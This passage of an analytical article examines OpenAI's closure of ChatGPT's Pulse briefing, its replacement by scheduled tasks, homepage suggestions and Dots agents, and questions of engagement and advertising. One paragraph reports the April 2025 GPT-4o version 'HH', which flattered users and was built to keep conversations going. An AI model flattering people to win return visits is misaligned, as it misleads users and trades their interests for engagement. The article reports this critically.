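OpenAI gave two reasons. It had learned that proactive features were most useful when they were "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". It had also seen "strong engagement" with the tasks it added to the Pulse part of the app, which it took as a sign that people valued a dedicated place for proactive work.

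These reasons explain OpenAI's preference for tasks better than its decision to close Pulse. Pulse was already personalised, Simo had specifically described it as steerable, and it was a dedicated place for proactive work, but it did not take action. OpenAI did not mention the cost of computing power, which it had earlier given as its reason for keeping Pulse on the Pro plan.

Pulse also closed during a wider reorganisation of ChatGPT. Ten days earlier, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Declares Chat Dead in Shift to Super App* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was planning its largest overhaul of the product so far, with coding tools and AI agents in one "super app". On 9 July, OpenAI announced the end of its Atlas browser and stopped people from starting new group chats. It explained the Atlas and Pulse closures in much the same way, as a chance to build what it had learned into other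 parts of ChatGPT. A company that is simplifying an app may close features that people like, so the closure of Pulse is weak evidence that it had failed.

Tasks were older than Pulse. When Pulse launched, VentureBeat described tasks as manual and Pulse as more automated. The June update gave tasks their own page, where users could see what was due to run and pause, edit or delete it. A monitoring task could search the web and check connected apps, then notify the user only if it found something worth reporting. ChatGPT could also pause tasks that a user had left unattended. These changes addressed two weaknesses in Pulse, which produced an edition even on quiet days and used computing power on editions that nobody opened.

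*ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* (Sood, 2026) reported limits ranging from three active tasks on the Go plan to 15 on Pro and Enterprise. On 25 August, OpenAI gave Free users three tasks as well, each running at most once a day. Eleven months after Pulse launched, Free users could therefore get a daily briefing from ChatGPT if they asked for one.

Meanwhile, Simo had told staff on 9 July that she planned to step down because her chronic illness had worsened, and that she would become an adviser to the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*. The report did not connect her decision with Pulse.

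### From briefings to agents

OpenAI soon returned to assistants that act without being asked. On 29 September 2026, it introduced Dots, which OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes as agents within ChatGPT that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". With access to the right accounts, a dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for its user. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta's Muse assistant and a similar product from the startup Instinct as rivals.

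Fry and Ahmed, who had presented Pulse to the press, were now presenting Dots. Fry had become head of ChatGPT's consumer business, and Ahmed had led the work on the new agents. Like Pulse, Dots began on the Pro plan, which by then started at $100 a month. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a small release would show how people used it. OpenAI had given the same two reasons for Pulse.

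OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December, nine weeks after the launch, and credited more efficient models. It had begun sending some tasks to cheaper models, and one of the newest, GPT-6.2 Sol, cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Pulse had spent nearly nine months on Pro without reaching Plus, although a nightly briefing is less demanding for a model than shopping and sending email. Cheaper models account for part of the difference, but OpenAI probably also cared more about getting Dots to a larger audience, since an agent that completes errands is much closer to the assistant Simo had described.

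### Who should start the work

Simo argued that an assistant should offer help before people ask, because they often do not know what to ask for. But the evidence OpenAI released about Pulse suggests that users' requests still mattered a great deal.

OpenAI found that many of its student testers started to like Pulse once they gave it instructions. This suggests that the overnight system could not work out what they needed from their chats alone.

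The evidence for this finding is weak, however. OpenAI did not publish the number of students, the share who felt this way or how it measured usefulness. It also had no comparison group that used Pulse for the same length of time without giving instructions. Pulse might have improved for those students anyway as it collected more chats and ratings.

The "strong engagement" with tasks supports the same conclusion, but the evidence has similar gaps. OpenAI did not give a figure or explain whether engagement meant creating tasks, reading the results or acting on them. The people who tried tasks inside Pulse were Pro subscribers, who were more likely than most to know what to ask a chatbot for, so their enthusiasm for writing their own instructions is a poor guide to what the people Simo had in mind would want.

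An Engadget reporter was closer to Simo's description. In *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, Bonifacic (2026) admitted to never having thought of asking ChatGPT to do something in the future. If a technology reporter overlooked the feature, many other users probably did too. People who do set up a briefing may like it very much. In *I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning*, Schwartz (2026) called it the first AI feature "that actually feels like an assistant".

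Unlike with Pulse, a user who sets up their own briefing decides to have one and may also decide what it covers. Someone who schedules a summary of tennis results every morning has decided both. Because ChatGPT is then repeating a known request, the briefing will rarely be irrelevant, but it also won't include things the user hadn't thought to look up, such as the Taiwanese train tickets in Seiler's case.

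OpenAI suggested that Pulse users replace the feature by asking ChatGPT for daily suggestions, based on their chats and emails, that they "might find useful or interesting". From that one request, ChatGPT would prepare a morning digest covering recurring interests, practical plans and matters it found in email, such as bills, school and appointments. The user requests the digest once, but ChatGPT chooses the items in it, so this version is still a proactive assistant and does much the same job as Pulse.

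OpenAI's later features divide the work in different ways:

| Feature | What the user does first | Who chooses the subjects | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | Switches on memory | ChatGPT, with guidance through Curate | Pro only, until its closure |
| Scheduled task on a named subject | Writes the request | The user | Free and paid plans |
| Scheduled daily suggestions | Asks once for suggestions | ChatGPT | Free and paid plans |
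| Homepage suggestions | Uses ChatGPT or connects other tools | ChatGPT | Eligible paid users |
| Dots | Sets up a dot | The user or ChatGPT | Plus and more expensive plans |

The homepage suggestions arrived on 14 August 2026, less than two months after the notice that Pulse would close. They appear without a request and draw on a person's conversation history and connected tools. OpenAI was therefore still predicting what people wanted, as it had with Pulse. A poor suggestion on the homepage is a minor inconvenience, since the user can ignore it and type in the empty chat box beside it, and OpenAI does not have to research the suggestions overnight.

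The best evidence for having an assistant act without being asked comes from Dots. Ortiz had been "one of the biggest skeptics" of proactive agents and had rarely found a helpful use for one. She set up a dot on a whim, gave it no further instructions and began receiving notifications about things it had found, which amazed her. Simo had expected this, but Ortiz is one reporter and did not describe the notifications. Dots also ran on much stronger models than Pulse had at launch, which may partly explain the result. A system that is better at predicting what users want needs less guidance, so the student testers' experience may have reflected the limits of the models in 2025 as much as any lasting preference for being asked.

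### Did an edition that ended avoid engagement-driven design?

Platformer called Pulse "a new feed to scroll", and the product team answered that every edition had an end. OpenAI does not appear to have published any usage figures for Pulse, such as how many Pro subscribers opened it, how often they returned or how many cards they read. Those figures could have helped to settle the argument.

Reporting on ChatGPT as a whole shows that OpenAI wanted more people to use it every day. In October 2025, within weeks of Pulse's launch, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews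 with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI described its aim as "healthy engagement".

The target of a 5% increase gave OpenAI a reason to encourage daily use, but so few ChatGPT users had Pulse that it could have done little to help unless OpenAI gave it to many more people. Instead, OpenAI delayed work on Pulse with a month of the year left. That would be an odd decision if the team had found that Pulse strongly increased daily visits, unless the computing cost made a wider release impossible.

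A high return rate for Pulse would not have shown that it was good for its readers, as an earlier ChatGPT update shows. In April 2025, OpenAI tested several versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on some of its users. Those users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the model's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to flatter people. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and within two days decided to withdraw it after users complained about the flattery. People had returned more often to a product that many of them disliked once they saw what it was doing.

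OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also examined time spent, surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and following 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that those with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, the ones who used it most. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because distress may have led people to use ChatGPT more. If heavy use did cause harm, a briefing that lasts a few minutes is a safer design than one that never ends. But the participants had conversations with ChatGPT, not briefings, so the study provides little evidence about short daily visits.

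OpenAI could have separated usefulness from habit with a randomised trial, sending one group of subscribers an edition every morning and another group an edition only when there was something worth reporting. If the daily group opened ChatGPT more often but acted on no more of the suggestions, and valued the feature no more highly when asked a month later, the extra visits would look like habit. The trial should also measure total time in ChatGPT, including conversations that began with a card.

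The closure also tested demand for Pulse, since anyone who missed it could replace it by typing one sentence. The share of regular readers who did so, and were still reading the new digest some months later, would show how many valued the briefing enough to ask for it. Some people would not have seen the notice, but a very low share would suggest that most had been reading Pulse because it appeared without their asking. OpenAI presumably has this figure but has not released it.

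### Advertising after Pulse

The code red memo delayed both Pulse and advertising. OpenAI later tested ads in ChatGPT, and on 4 June 2026 it began showing them to Free and Go users in the United Kingdom, while Plus and Pro remained free of ads. On 17 June it announced the closure of Pulse, which had only ever been available on Pro. The critics had expected ads to appear in Pulse once it was popular and widely available. It never reached that point, so their prediction was never tested.

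The order of events counts against the stronger suspicion that OpenAI built Pulse mainly as a place for ads. The company found that it could sell ads in ordinary chats without a feed, and it closed Pulse just as its advertising was spreading to new countries. If OpenAI had seen the morning briefing as valuable ad space, it would have had reason to keep it and move it to a cheaper plan.

Scheduled tasks have since created the conditions that worried the critics. From August 2026, ChatGPT could send Free users, whose plan carries ads, a daily digest of subjects it chose. When OpenAI extended tasks to these users, it did not say whether ads could appear with the results or whether a digest's contents could be used to target ads. A month earlier, by contrast, it had promised not to target ads using connected medical records or conversations that drew on them.

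OpenAI's need for income has also grown. In *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, Constantin (2026) reports that Brockman told staff on 3 December 2026 that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important measure. Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" that took a second step to turn into revenue, and told staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years. Revenue had ended November nearly 20% below target, while advertising was growing fast. A daily briefing on the Free plan brings in no subscription fee, so the second step would have to be an ad, a purchase or an upgrade to a paid plan.
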